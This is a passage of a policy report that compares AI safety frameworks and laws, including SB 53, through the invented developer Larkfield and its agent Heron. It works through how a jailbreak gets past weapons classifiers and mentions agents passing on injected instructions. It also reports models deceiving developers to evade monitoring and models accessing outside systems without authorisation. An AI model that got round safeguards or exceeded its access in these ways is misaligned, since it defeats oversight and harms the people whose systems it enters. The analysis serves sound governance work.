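Under the Partnership on AI's guidance, Larkfield should look for and respond to both problems. Its internal evaluation has to cover fairness as well as misuse, and the review team should include people from ethics, security and social science (guideline 6). Red teams should repeatedly test Heron and its planned safeguards during development (guideline 8).

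Barrett and colleagues also cover both problems. Under their guidance, Larkfield should identify effects on people's fundamental rights (Map 1.1) and possible severe harms (Map 5.1). Bias can fall under either heading. One employer using Heron might wrongly reject a few applicants, but if thousands of employers used it, almost all of them could reject the same people. Barrett and colleagues call this correlated bias, and list it with weapons and loss of control as a possible source of severe harm.

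Under Anthropic's policy, only the weapons result matters. Heron has crossed the threshold for known chemical or biological weapons, so Larkfield needs the protections that go with it. The policy doesn't cover the hiring problem. Anthropic has other policies for such harms, but Larkfield copied only this one, so it would need to write something else to cover the problem.

The documents also differ on outside testing. The Partnership on AI makes it a minimum practice to give external researchers enough access, computing resources and time before deployment (guideline 7). Anthropic's policy calls for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate" (section 3.3), and Barrett and colleagues list independent auditing as one example of a control to use where appropriate (Manage 1.3).

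Anthropic includes bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find flaws, in the protections it promises to maintain against jailbreaks. The Partnership mentions them only as an extra, under its guideline on security weaknesses.

### The release decision

Larkfield adds classifiers to block requests about weapons. Outside testers then find a jailbreak that gets past them once in every 200 attempts.

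Attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1-in-200 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − (199/200)²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If Larkfield closes an account after ten suspicious attempts, the chance falls to about 5% per account. An attacker could open more accounts, so Larkfield would also need to check who its customers are. The minimum practices in the Partnership on AI's guideline 11 include content filters, limits on the number of requests, identity checks, and regular tests of how well the controls resist jailbreaks.

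None of the documents sets a threshold for deciding whether 5% is low enough. The Partnership expects Larkfield to have written its own rule for when not to release a model (guideline 5). Larkfield has to wait if its rule was to fix every known jailbreak, but it can probably launch if the rule was to reduce the risk as far as practicable.

Anthropic's plan for this threshold instead requires classifiers to be at least as robust as the first set it used for this purpose. Larkfield could run the new jailbreak against its own original classifiers and compare the results. If the new classifiers do at least as well and the other protections are in place, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the launch (section 3.4). They must also explain in a Risk Report why they think the benefits justify the remaining risk.

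Anthropic's two promises to delay cover only models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, so they wouldn't apply to Heron, which hasn't crossed it. Launching without the weapons protections would break the policy, but launching with them would not, even if some risk remained.

Anthropic also does not specify a level of overall risk at which a release must stop. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It released both models at that higher rating. That may have been a sound decision, since a low risk can be worth taking. But a reader of the policy could not have predicted whether a rating of "moderate" would have stopped the release.

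The Berkeley profile has the clearest instruction to stop. Larkfield should not proceed if Heron presents a substantial chance of catastrophe that Larkfield hasn't adequately guarded against (Map 1.5 and Manage 1.1). Larkfield still has to decide whether a 5% chance per account is "substantial" after allowing for everything else an attacker would need to do. The hiring problem also matters to this decision, because the limits are meant to cover significant harms as well as catastrophic ones.

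### Disclosure

Under the Partnership on AI's guidance, Larkfield would publish Heron's "key ingredients", its test results, and any gaps in the testing when the model launches (guideline 9). It would also disclose Heron's environmental impact and any severe effects it expects Heron to have on jobs (guidelines 20 and 22).

Anthropic publishes a system card with each release but publishes Risk Reports on a separate schedule. Suppose Heron launches the day after the cut-off date for one Risk Report. Larkfield can publish that report up to 30 days later and the next one up to six months after that, so readers might wait about seven months for a report that has to cover Heron. This wait would apply mainly to models that resemble earlier ones, because a significantly more capable model needs a separate analysis at launch.

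A Risk Report includes the company's argument that the benefits are worth the risks, which the Partnership doesn't ask for. It doesn't have to cover energy use or the approach to training data, which the Partnership does ask for. A reader would therefore learn more about how Larkfield made Heron from the Partnership's disclosures, and more about why it released Heron from a Risk Report. In either case, the reader mostly has to trust Larkfield's own account. GovAI considers the Risk Reports and Roadmaps valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

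Barrett and colleagues pay more attention to who needs the information. They list developers who build on the model, regulators, users and affected communities (Govern 4.2). Larkfield might need to tell recruitment firms about the hiring problem in some detail, while sharing the jailbreak method only with auditors and others who could help fix it.

### Monitoring and the companies that build on Heron

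A travel firm now uses Heron to build a booking assistant, which starts buying non-refundable tickets that customers didn't ask for. Thousands of people lose money, though nobody is in danger.

If Larkfield has followed the Partnership on AI's guidance, the travel firm already has documentation on Heron's limits and on how to build with it safely (guideline 10). The firm can report the fault through a secure channel, and Larkfield should be monitoring for such problems (guidelines 12 and 13). Larkfield should also notify regulators and business partners if the incident meets its criteria for a critical one.

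The Berkeley profile divides the work similarly. Under Govern 2.1, the travel firm assesses the risks of bookings, while Larkfield investigates faults in the model. Larkfield should also have a procedure for responding to previously unidentified risks (Manage 2.3).

Anthropic's policy doesn't apply to unwanted plane tickets. Its monitoring is for catastrophic misuse and sabotage, and it sets no duties towards companies that build on a model. The closest provision is the Responsible Scaling Officer's review of major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, but that review doesn't give the travel firm any information.

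### Opening the weights

After a year of API sales, Larkfield wants to publish Heron's weights. The filters, account limits and identity checks run on Larkfield's own computers, so people who download the model can run it without them. They can then make as many attempts as they like, so the 5% estimate no longer applies.

On its website, the Partnership on AI advises Larkfield to restrict access first. Larkfield could avoid this advice by publishing the weights without any tools and calling Heron an advanced model. But the Partnership on AI repeats the advice in its checklist for advanced open models, where it specifically mentions agents. In the same checklist, it suggests holding open models to "a higher bar" in evaluations, since the provider can do less after release. It also suggests fine-tuning the model to behave as badly as possible, as a test. For Heron, this would show how much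 help with weapons people could get from a modified copy.

Under the Berkeley profile, Larkfield should publish the weights only if no substantial risks or harms have emerged during the restricted release (Manage 2.4). Larkfield's tests found that Heron helps with a biological weapon, so the developer should keep the weights private unless it can remove that ability in a way that lasts.

Anthropic's policy has no rule about publishing weights, but it would be very hard for Larkfield to publish Heron's without breaking it. The company has promised to maintain classifiers, access controls and security for the weights of any model above this threshold, and none of these protections would remain on a downloaded copy. A commitment that Anthropic wrote for a model on its own servers therefore works as a ban on open release.

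All three documents lead to the same answer for Heron as it stands. The choice of document matters most for models just below a threshold. If Heron had fallen just short of the weapons threshold, Anthropic's policy would give Larkfield no particular reason to keep the weights private. The Partnership would still advise restricted access first because Heron is an agent, and Barrett and colleagues would still recommend long testing if Heron was near the frontier.

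### Retirement

Larkfield eventually replaces Heron. If Larkfield has followed the Partnership on AI's guideline 14, it already has a decommissioning policy. It can also choose to keep monitoring a retired model for leaks and for continuing effects on other products. The Berkeley profile follows the NIST framework in calling for a plan to retire systems safely (Govern 1.7).

Anthropic's policy has no rule for retiring a model. Its Risk Reports have to cover public models and some internal ones, so they could stop covering Heron when Larkfield withdraws it. Anyone who stole the stored weights could still use them. The weapons protections should continue to apply, but readers would learn less about them.

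If Larkfield has published the weights, none of this helps much, because it can't recall the copies people already have.

### The nine steps compared

| Step | Partnership on AI guidance | Anthropic's policy | Berkeley profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Write a pre-systems card, forecast abilities and start small (guidelines 2 and 4) | Get approval for relevant development decisions (section 4) | Set risk limits and decide whether to begin (Map 1.5, Manage 1.1) |
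| Internal use | Test and secure the model (closed checklist) | Report on internal models that pose significantly greater risks (section 3.1) | Decide again and keep a way to shut the model down (Manage 1.1 and 2.4) |
| Evaluation | Test for bias, misuse and other harms, and use red teams (guidelines 6 and 8) | Test abilities and behaviour linked to catastrophe (section 3.3) | Identify foreseeable and severe harms, and use red teams (Map 1.1 and 5.1, Measure 1.1) |
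| Outside testing | Give outside researchers access before release (guideline 7) | Use outside evaluators "as appropriate" (section 3.3) | Use independent audits where appropriate (Manage 1.3) |
| Release decision | Apply the company's own rule on when not to release (guideline 5) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide (section 3.4) | Stop if the risk exceeds the limits (Map 1.5, Manage 1.1) |
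| Disclosure | Publish ingredients, test results and effects on the environment and jobs (guidelines 9, 20 and 22) | Publish regular Risk Reports and some separate analyses (section 3.1) | Inform builders, regulators, users and affected communities (Govern 4.2) |
| Monitoring | Watch for faults, unfairness and misuse, and report incidents (guidelines 12 and 13) | Keep to the safeguards described or report the changes (section 3.2) | Track risks and respond to new ones (Measure 3.2, Manage 2.3) |
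| Opening the weights | Restrict access first (advice for frontier models) | No specific rule | Publish only if a restricted release shows no substantial risks (Manage 2.4) |
| Retirement | Set criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring (guideline 14) | No specific rule | Plan a safe retirement (Govern 1.7) |

### Where the documents overlap

Larkfield can use much of the same work for all three documents. It can have one team test whether Heron helps with weapons, have red teams attack the safeguards, and publish the results in a system card. This work would cover much of the Partnership on AI's guidelines 6, 8, 9 and 11, Anthropic's plan for the weapons threshold, and four or five of the Berkeley profile's nine minimum steps. Protecting the weights from theft also counts towards all three.

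Ties between the groups partly explain the similarities. Barrett sat on the Partnership on AI's working group, as did Jared Mueller of Anthropic. The Partnership on AI also refers providers to a draft of the Berkeley profile for help with its guideline on security weaknesses.

But the same test result can lead to different actions. If Heron had given only slight help with weapons, Larkfield would have had no new duty under Anthropic's policy. Under the Partnership's guidance, it would still have had to address the risk and report on it. Larkfield can therefore use the same evidence for each document, but it needs to make a separate judgement for each.

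### Where they differ

The three documents differ most in the harms they cover. Suppose Larkfield paid its data workers less than a living wage and trained Heron in a region short of water. The wages would breach the Partnership on AI's guideline 17, and under guideline 20 the company should measure and report the environmental impact. Barrett and colleagues include environmental impacts among the foreseeable effects on society, and they expanded their treatment of job disruption in version 1.1, but none of their nine minimum steps mentions data workers' pay. Neither problem would affect Larkfield's standing under Anthropic's policy.

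The events that trigger duties also differ between the documents. When Larkfield moves Heron from internal use to an API, the Partnership's website lists 22 guidelines for it instead of 8, even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's thresholds stay the same, but public release brings Heron into the next Risk Report. If Larkfield then kept Heron on the API and trained it further until it crossed another of Anthropic's thresholds, Anthropic's policy would call for more protections. The Partnership's list would still have 22 guidelines, though the Partnership would encourage Larkfield to go through them again if the update was significant.

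A company can easily identify its release type, but this doesn't show how dangerous the model is. Measured ability is a better indicator of danger, but Larkfield's tests might not reveal everything Heron can do, and Larkfield would then believe it had no extra duties. The Berkeley profile partly avoids both problems because its minimum steps apply at every major stage, whatever the tests have found so far.

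Under all three documents, the company that profits from Heron decides whether to release it. The Partnership suggests structures such as independent safety boards and ethics reviews but doesn't say who should have the final word. Anthropic leaves most decisions to two named officers, while the Berkeley profile has the risk and audit teams report directly to the board. Naming the decision-makers makes it clear whom to hold responsible but doesn't make them more cautious.

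### Two tempting misreadings

For weapons, Anthropic's policy is partly a more detailed version of the Partnership on AI's guidance for frontier models. The Partnership tells Larkfield to test for malicious uses and restrict them, and Anthropic describes which abilities to look for and which protections to add.

The comparison does not hold outside that area. The Partnership on AI treats possible misuse in a chemical or biological attack as a sign of an advanced model, the category below frontier. A specialised biology model could therefore cross Anthropic's weapons threshold without being a frontier model by the Partnership's definition. Larkfield could also follow Anthropic's policy fully while ignoring the Partnership's frontier guidelines on documentation for developers, retirement, wages, human rights and the environment.

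Anthropic also includes provisions that have no counterpart among the 22 guidelines, such as the promises to delay if competitors have strong safety measures (Appendix A) and the threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. These provisions concern competition between companies and the speed of the whole field, while the Partnership's guidelines concern one provider and its model.

The guidance is weaker than a developer framework at stopping a release, since Larkfield has to write its own rule. It could also be read as a weaker version of such a framework that still lacks proper thresholds.

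But at several steps the guidance requires more than Anthropic's policy does. Larkfield has to let outside researchers test Heron before launch, whether or not the model has crossed a threshold. It also has to create a channel for outsiders to report incidents, tell regulators about critical incidents, and pay data workers more than a living wage. The guidance has no capability thresholds, but that doesn't weaken these duties, and adding thresholds would not make the guidance equivalent to Anthropic's policy.

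A company that chose only one document would therefore leave gaps. If Larkfield used only the guidance, it might discover that Heron helps with weapons but have no agreed point at which to stop. If it used only Anthropic's policy, it might guard Heron carefully against terrorists while employers used the model to reject qualified applicants. The Berkeley profile covers both problems, but it covers weapons in less detail than Anthropic's policy does.

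### Independent review at three strengths

All three documents use similar words to call for outsiders to check the company's work. The Partnership on AI refers to independent third parties who audit models, Anthropic to "external review", and Barrett and colleagues to "independent auditing". A company could claim to support independent review under any of them, but the duties differ greatly in strength.

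The Partnership's version is the strongest for an ordinary release. External testing before launch is a minimum practice for Heron, and Larkfield should change its plans if the testers find problems. The Partnership concedes, though, that thorough third-party auditing "remains an open challenge". In the Berkeley profile, independent auditing is only an example of a control, so Larkfield could choose other controls and record its reasons.

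Anthropic's version gives reviewers an almost complete Risk Report, but the policy wouldn't require a full review for Heron, which hasn't crossed the automated-research threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't requested one for the August 2026 report.

An earlier review of this kind concerned Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material from the company and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published a summary on 8 May and expected Anthropic to change the public report. Anthropic had already decided that Opus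 4.6 fell short of a lower threshold for AI research, so its policy probably didn't require this review.

METR criticized the report's argument, and the risk may still have been very low. But Anthropic's own staff had approved a report that a qualified outsider found inadequate, which is a good reason to make such reviews routine. The review came about three months after Opus 4.6 went on sale, too late to affect the decision to launch, though it could still improve the report.

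Anthropic sometimes does more than its policy requires. METR also tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's system card described the results as consistent with the company's own assessment. But Larkfield copied only the written policy, so it could skip such tests whenever it judged them inappropriate. The best arrangement would combine the Partnership's timing with Anthropic's access, so that reviewers saw the full evidence while the company could still change its mind.

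### Agents that deal with other agents

Suppose the travel firm's booking assistant starts negotiating with agents that airlines have built on other companies' models. Testing Heron alone would not reveal the risks of this interaction. Even if each agent has passed its own tests, together they could push up prices, overload a booking system by responding to one another, or pass on a malicious instruction that one of them picked up from a website.

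None of the three documents handles this risk well, though the Partnership on AI's comes closest. The Partnership tells Larkfield to study how Heron might behave in unexpected settings (guideline 1) and to monitor "risks from combining the model with others" (guideline 12). It doesn't explain how to do this when the other models belong to competitors and Larkfield can see only its own side of the exchange.

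Several AI systems can cause harm by interacting even if each one is sound. This differs from the failures Barrett and colleagues cover, which happen in many places at once because many systems share a flaw. It also differs from sabotage by a company's own AI systems, which Anthropic's policy covers, because no agent needs to have harmful goals.

This is difficult partly because nobody yet has a reliable method to recommend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) introduces a companion report that includes "multi-agent stability" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It describes multi-agent systems and the supply chains behind agents as areas of ongoing research. Developers, the companies that deploy agents, cloud platforms and open-source projects also share the responsibility.

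Least privilege, another of the ten principles, is easier to apply now. It means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For example, the travel firm could let its assistant compare flights and hold a seat but require the customer to approve the payment. This wouldn't stop the agents from affecting one another in unexpected ways, but it would limit how much money a customer could lose before a person noticed.

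## How separate standards efforts are made to fit together

Barrett and colleagues meant the Berkeley profile to be a separate complement to the Partnership on AI's guidance, and Barrett contributed to both. A shared author can help keep two documents from contradicting each other. But a provider also needs to know whether work done to follow one document will count towards the other, and standards writers have several more formal ways to arrange this.

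### Profiles and mappings

The simplest way to make separate standards fit together is to build on one that companies already use, as Barrett and colleagues did with the NIST framework. They kept NIST's numbering, so a company that already files records under Measure 1.3, for example, can file its evidence about a foundation model there too.

The drawback is that a profile depends on its base. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) notes that NIST is revising its 2023 framework. If NIST changes the numbering, every profile will need renumbering too.

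A mapping, or crosswalk, links related parts of documents that have different structures. Barrett and colleagues published one alongside version 1.1 of their profile, matching their guidance to ISO/IEC 23894, the EU AI Act and the Seoul commitments. A developer can look up a step in the profile and see which of these other documents it might also count toward. In related work on transparency, the Partnership on AI compared what developers are expected to document under eight policy frameworks and recommended ways to make the frameworks compatible.

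Some researchers merge the clauses instead of just matching them. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, did this for transport systems that run AI in vehicles, roadside equipment and the cloud. They listed 154 obligations: 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and 62 from the NIST framework. They grouped these into 12 controls, linked each control to its source clauses, and defined 20 records that a company could use as evidence. Sixteen of the 20 count towards all three documents. A company running a full system would need 20 records instead of the 37 required to prepare evidence for each document separately, a reduction of 45.9%.

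The researchers drew up the list of separate records themselves, so the saving depends partly on their choices. They also say that the results describe the structure of their catalogue and don't show that a company using it would be ready to comply. Each control stands for about 13 obligations on average, so a company could mark one as complete without meeting every obligation it covers. An auditor can check for this by following the links back to the clauses.

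Dhiman argues that many mappings are misleading because they make the three documents look interchangeable. Only the EU AI Act is legally binding, and it applies to particular AI systems, not to an organisation's procedures. The Act also treats a system that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk largely because that purpose is on a list, whereas a lender following NIST would estimate the risk in context and might find it low.

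Dhiman proposes keeping one library of controls and evidence but recording a separate risk verdict for each document. This seems right. The lender can use the same test results three times, but its own low estimate of risk doesn't release it from the legal duties.

### Dividing the work and supplying the tests

Documents can also fit together by covering different subjects. ISO and IEC have separate standards for AI management systems (42001), risk management (23894), impact assessment (42005), life-cycle processes (5338) and the governance of organisations that use AI (38507). Barrett and colleagues leave the needs of particular industries and the security of a company's network equipment to other guidance. The Berkeley centre later published a separate profile for AI agents.

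Dividing the work lets specialists write each part, but some practical questions may not be covered by any group. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) argues that general standards clarify what an organisation should govern, but not how to do it in software. The developer of an AI agent still has to work out where to check an approval limit, how to block an unsafe action, and what to record so that someone can later replay a disputed action.

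Sometimes one group supplies the tests that another group's guidance calls for. The Partnership on AI tells providers to evaluate their models but doesn't name a test. MLCommons, a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society experts, builds such tests. An early version of its safety benchmark, announced in April 2024, measured how language models responded to prompts in several categories of hazard, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*.

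The two organisations held an online workshop in October 2024. Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* (2024) reports that participants wanted different tests for different companies. A model provider should run benchmarks and red teaming straight after the initial training, because red teams can find weaknesses that a fixed set of questions misses. A company that fine-tunes the model should test it again during that process, and one that builds it into a product should retest when the model is updated.

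Participants also wanted to keep some test questions private. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the dangerous requests in a public benchmark but only 80% of similar requests that its developer has never seen. The public score would mostly show that the developer had trained for the test. OpenAI faced a related problem in 2026, when it suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers to a hacking benchmark.

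The workshop brought the guidance and the tests closer together but did not fully connect them. The Partnership on AI published its checklists the following month. For internal and external evaluation, the checklist for restricted frontier models refers providers to the Frontier Model Forum, not to MLCommons. The workshop report also did not give a score that a model should reach before release. A provider could therefore get a poor result on the benchmark and still have followed the guideline, as long as it addressed the risks in some way.

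### Pooling practice and sharing a form

The Frontier Model Forum starts from its member companies' existing practices. It found that each member's framework covers at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems. It also found that members use different names for the same two steps of checking a model against a capability threshold, then judging whether safeguards make it fit to release or train further.

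The Forum found no agreement on what to compare a model with. Some thresholds measure risk against a fixed point in the past. Others measure how much a model adds to existing risk, which allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If each company releases a model only when it raises the current level of risk by no more than 10%, seven releases in a row can almost double the risk (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95) without any company breaking its rule. A fixed baseline would prevent this, but could hold back a careful company while less careful ones carried on. The Forum suggests that harmonised practice might help, since no company can solve the problem alone.

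Pooling companies' practices is a good way to find common terms and unsettled questions, but it doesn't reliably show whether common practice is good enough, because the Forum is describing its own members' practices. The survey would show consensus even if every member had overlooked the same danger.

A common reporting form lets companies follow different practices but has them describe these under the same headings. The main example comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, begun in 2023 by the G7 group of large democracies, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, launched a form for reporting on the code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round produced 25 reports.

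The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It is simpler for small companies, covers agents, and distinguishes between model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Organisations can report at any time, but they must report by 1 September 2026 to be included in the OECD's next review.

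The list of pledges also includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school, which have little in common with a frontier developer. The separate questions for each role should make comparisons easier, but only among companies that take part. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* reports that Anthropic and Google had pledged to join the first round. Neither was on the list for version 2.0 at its launch.

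The OECD also says that listing a company is not an endorsement or certification. The form can make it easier to notice that one developer uses outside testers and another doesn't, but it doesn't require the second developer to use them.

### Outside testing in a mapping

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, hires an outside laboratory to test its agent Heron for three weeks before the API launch. Someone making a mapping might put the following clauses in one row under "independent evaluation". The last column shows how much that heading would leave out.

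| Document | What it asks for | Could Larkfield use only its own staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI guidance, guideline 7 | Enough access, computing resources and time for outside researchers, and independent audits | No |
| NIST framework, Measure 1.3 | Internal experts who weren't front-line developers "and/or independent assessors" | Yes |
| Berkeley profile, Measure 1.1 | Independent red-teaming organisations "as appropriate" | Yes, if it judged outside help unnecessary |
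| Anthropic's policy, section 3.3 | Outside evaluators "as appropriate" | Yes, on the same condition |
| Seoul commitments | An explanation of how outsiders, if any, take part | Yes, if it said so |

A single document can set the same duty at different strengths for different types of release. For a research release of a frontier model, for example, the Partnership on AI's guidance treats independent audits as an extra rather than a minimum practice. An accurate mapping between standards would therefore need a separate entry for each release type.

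ISO's general standards are harder to place in the table. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared five company frameworks with international risk-management standards and found that the standards rarely include third-party testing. The nearest match is "consultation", which means asking people for feedback to inform a decision. Asking for an expert's opinion is much weaker than letting the expert test the model, so entering "consultation" in the empty space would overstate the match.

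Larkfield could still use one report from the laboratory for every row. The report would need to record who tested Heron, how independent they were, which version they used, what access and computing power they had, how long they spent and what they found. Larkfield would add a note of what it changed before the launch.

Each document would still require some work of its own. The Partnership on AI also asks for public disclosure of the methods, results and gaps. Barrett and colleagues want red teams to test the model before its additional fine-tuning and then test the final version, in case the fine-tuning introduced new weaknesses. If Larkfield planned to publish the weights, the testers should also check whether further training could remove the safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy, Larkfield would have to connect the findings to its argument about catastrophic risk.

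None of the five documents sets a required amount of testing. The closest is a guideline that Barrett and colleagues quote from Anthropic, that experts should together spend more than 100 hours on a subject. If the laboratory assigned two people for three 40-hour weeks, they would have 240 hours, or 60 hours per subject if they split the time equally between biology, hacking, sabotage and bias. Larkfield could show that outside testing had happened before release, but the time spent on each subject would be well short of the guideline's 100 hours, the only figure available.

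### Where the joins fail

People who map one framework's terms to another's can also match terms that have different meanings. In risk-management standards, "risk evaluation" is the step where an organisation compares its findings with its limits and judges whether the risk is acceptable. AI companies use "model evaluation" for a test of what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues warn that people can easily confuse the two. A company that treated them as equivalent might record a benchmark score where it should have recorded its decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

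Mappings also go out of date. In January 2025, Barrett and colleagues wrote that their term "frontier model" roughly corresponded to "dual-use foundation models" in a US executive order. The government rescinded the order on 20 January, and they added a footnote saying that they had finished the profile before then.

Butt and colleagues had similar trouble with the EU AI Act. In April 2026 they wrote that its high-risk rules would apply from August 2026, but noted a proposal to delay them. Dhiman reports that on 7 May EU negotiators agreed to move the date to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The 12 controls didn't need to change, but a company planning from the old date would have had the wrong deadline.

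A change of substance is more serious. In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues described how Anthropic linked each capability threshold to a set of required safeguards. Four months later, for future models, Anthropic replaced these fixed lists with arguments that the risk is low. A mapping between the old lists and another standard's clauses would still look complete, but the lists would no longer describe the company's policy.

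Dhiman publishes his mappings in a machine-readable, version-controlled form so he can update them as deadlines and annexes change. This makes corrections easier, though somebody still has to notice that a document has changed and decide whether the old match still holds. A mapping should at least give the version and date of every document it covers.

A subtler problem is that these documents cite one another. The Partnership on AI refers providers to the Berkeley draft and the Frontier Model Forum, and Barrett and colleagues cite the Partnership and the Forum. Five of the six member companies whose frameworks the Forum lists also had staff in the Partnership's working group.

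The 100-hour figure began as Anthropic's advice, based on its own red teaming, and Barrett and colleagues repeated it. If the Partnership adopted it from them and a mapping then listed all three, a reader might mistake one company's experience for agreement among three groups. The three citations would be stronger evidence if each group had separately tested what longer sessions found that shorter ones missed. Similarly, METR's criticism of Anthropic's Risk Report is better evidence for outside review than several documents that recommend it.

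A risk can fall between the scopes of two standards even if both are sound. In the transport systems that Butt and colleagues studied, a cloud company could update a model, the update could change how roadside equipment behaves, and the danger could appear in a vehicle. Three companies would each hold part of the record, and none could reconstruct the whole event alone, even though each might have followed its own standard properly.

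Butt and colleagues assign each control to the place where a company can enforce it and collect the evidence. Their software also flags evidence that crosses company boundaries, so the companies know where they have to cooperate. But it can't make them share their logs, and they would probably need to sign a contract for that before anything goes wrong.

### One standard or several

A single common standard would remove much of this work, because companies could prepare evidence once. It would also let outsiders compare companies directly. Outsiders can't currently tell whether two companies' thresholds represent the same danger because, as Ziosi and colleagues found, the thresholds rarely refer to how likely or severe the harm would be. Aviation has a common limit, which requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous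 flying. A shared limit for AI would also address risk creep, because companies couldn't keep taking slightly more risk than their rivals.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that industries such as nuclear engineering can often base their estimates on components' past failure rates. AI developers have no such history for the disasters they are trying to prevent. A number shared across companies might look precise without being reliable, and if it were wrong, every company would make the same mistake.

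Another argument for having several documents is that some can be updated quickly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026. Companies can try out new practices, such as quick tests that trigger a deeper assessment, and standards bodies can adopt the ones that work. But a company can also use this freedom to weaken its own rules, as Anthropic's critics might say it did in February.

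Having several documents is useful because they do different jobs. A law can compel a company to act, a certificate can reassure its customers, and a benchmark can measure one kind of behaviour. Participants in the Partnership on AI workshop similarly said that providers and application developers need different guidance.

The case for a common standard is strongest for the parts that every document needs: definitions, the baseline for measuring added risk, and the contents of a test report. Agreeing on these wouldn't require settling how much risk is acceptable. It would still help outside testing a great deal, because a regulator, a customer and a rival laboratory could all read the same report and see how many hours the testers had, what access they got and whether they finished before launch.

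## How law uses company frameworks and industry standards

A regulator could read the evidence in a shared test report but would also need legal grounds to act on it. Lawmakers have mostly provided these grounds by requiring companies to publish and follow frameworks, instead of writing detailed safety rules themselves. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds signs of an emerging consensus on this approach, even though the US federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

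### California's Senate Bill 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that the public can monitor and the state can enforce.

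As enacted, the Act covers "frontier developers", which train foundation models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. The Act would therefore cover a company that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its first training run and 3 × 10²⁵ in later training, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. Developers can easily calculate this total, but the threshold does not account for efficiency gains.

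Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, secure unreleased weights, respond to incidents and manage the risks of using their models internally. They must review the framework every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

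The framework has to address catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harms such as biased hiring decisions, however many people they affect.

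Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies that already publish system cards can include most of this information in them.

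Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks of using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The state could therefore learn about risks from a model the company never plans to release.

#### Which incidents count

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

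This narrow definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and deaths or injuries that result from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

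In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. If nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive its developer, such a break-in probably wouldn't be a critical safety incident under California law, and the state could learn about it only if the company chose to disclose it. A duty to report serious near misses would give the state earlier warning.

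#### Penalties

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, report an incident, or follow the company's own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is less than an hour's sales, so the threat of a public lawsuit may matter more than the penalty unless there are many violations. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same reporting duties, but the civil penalty applies only to large ones.

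The Act also forbids companies from punishing employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation. This protection matters because outsiders usually can't see whether a company has skipped a test that its framework calls for.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on published frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has adopted a similar approach in Senate Bill 315.

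### How a standard becomes binding

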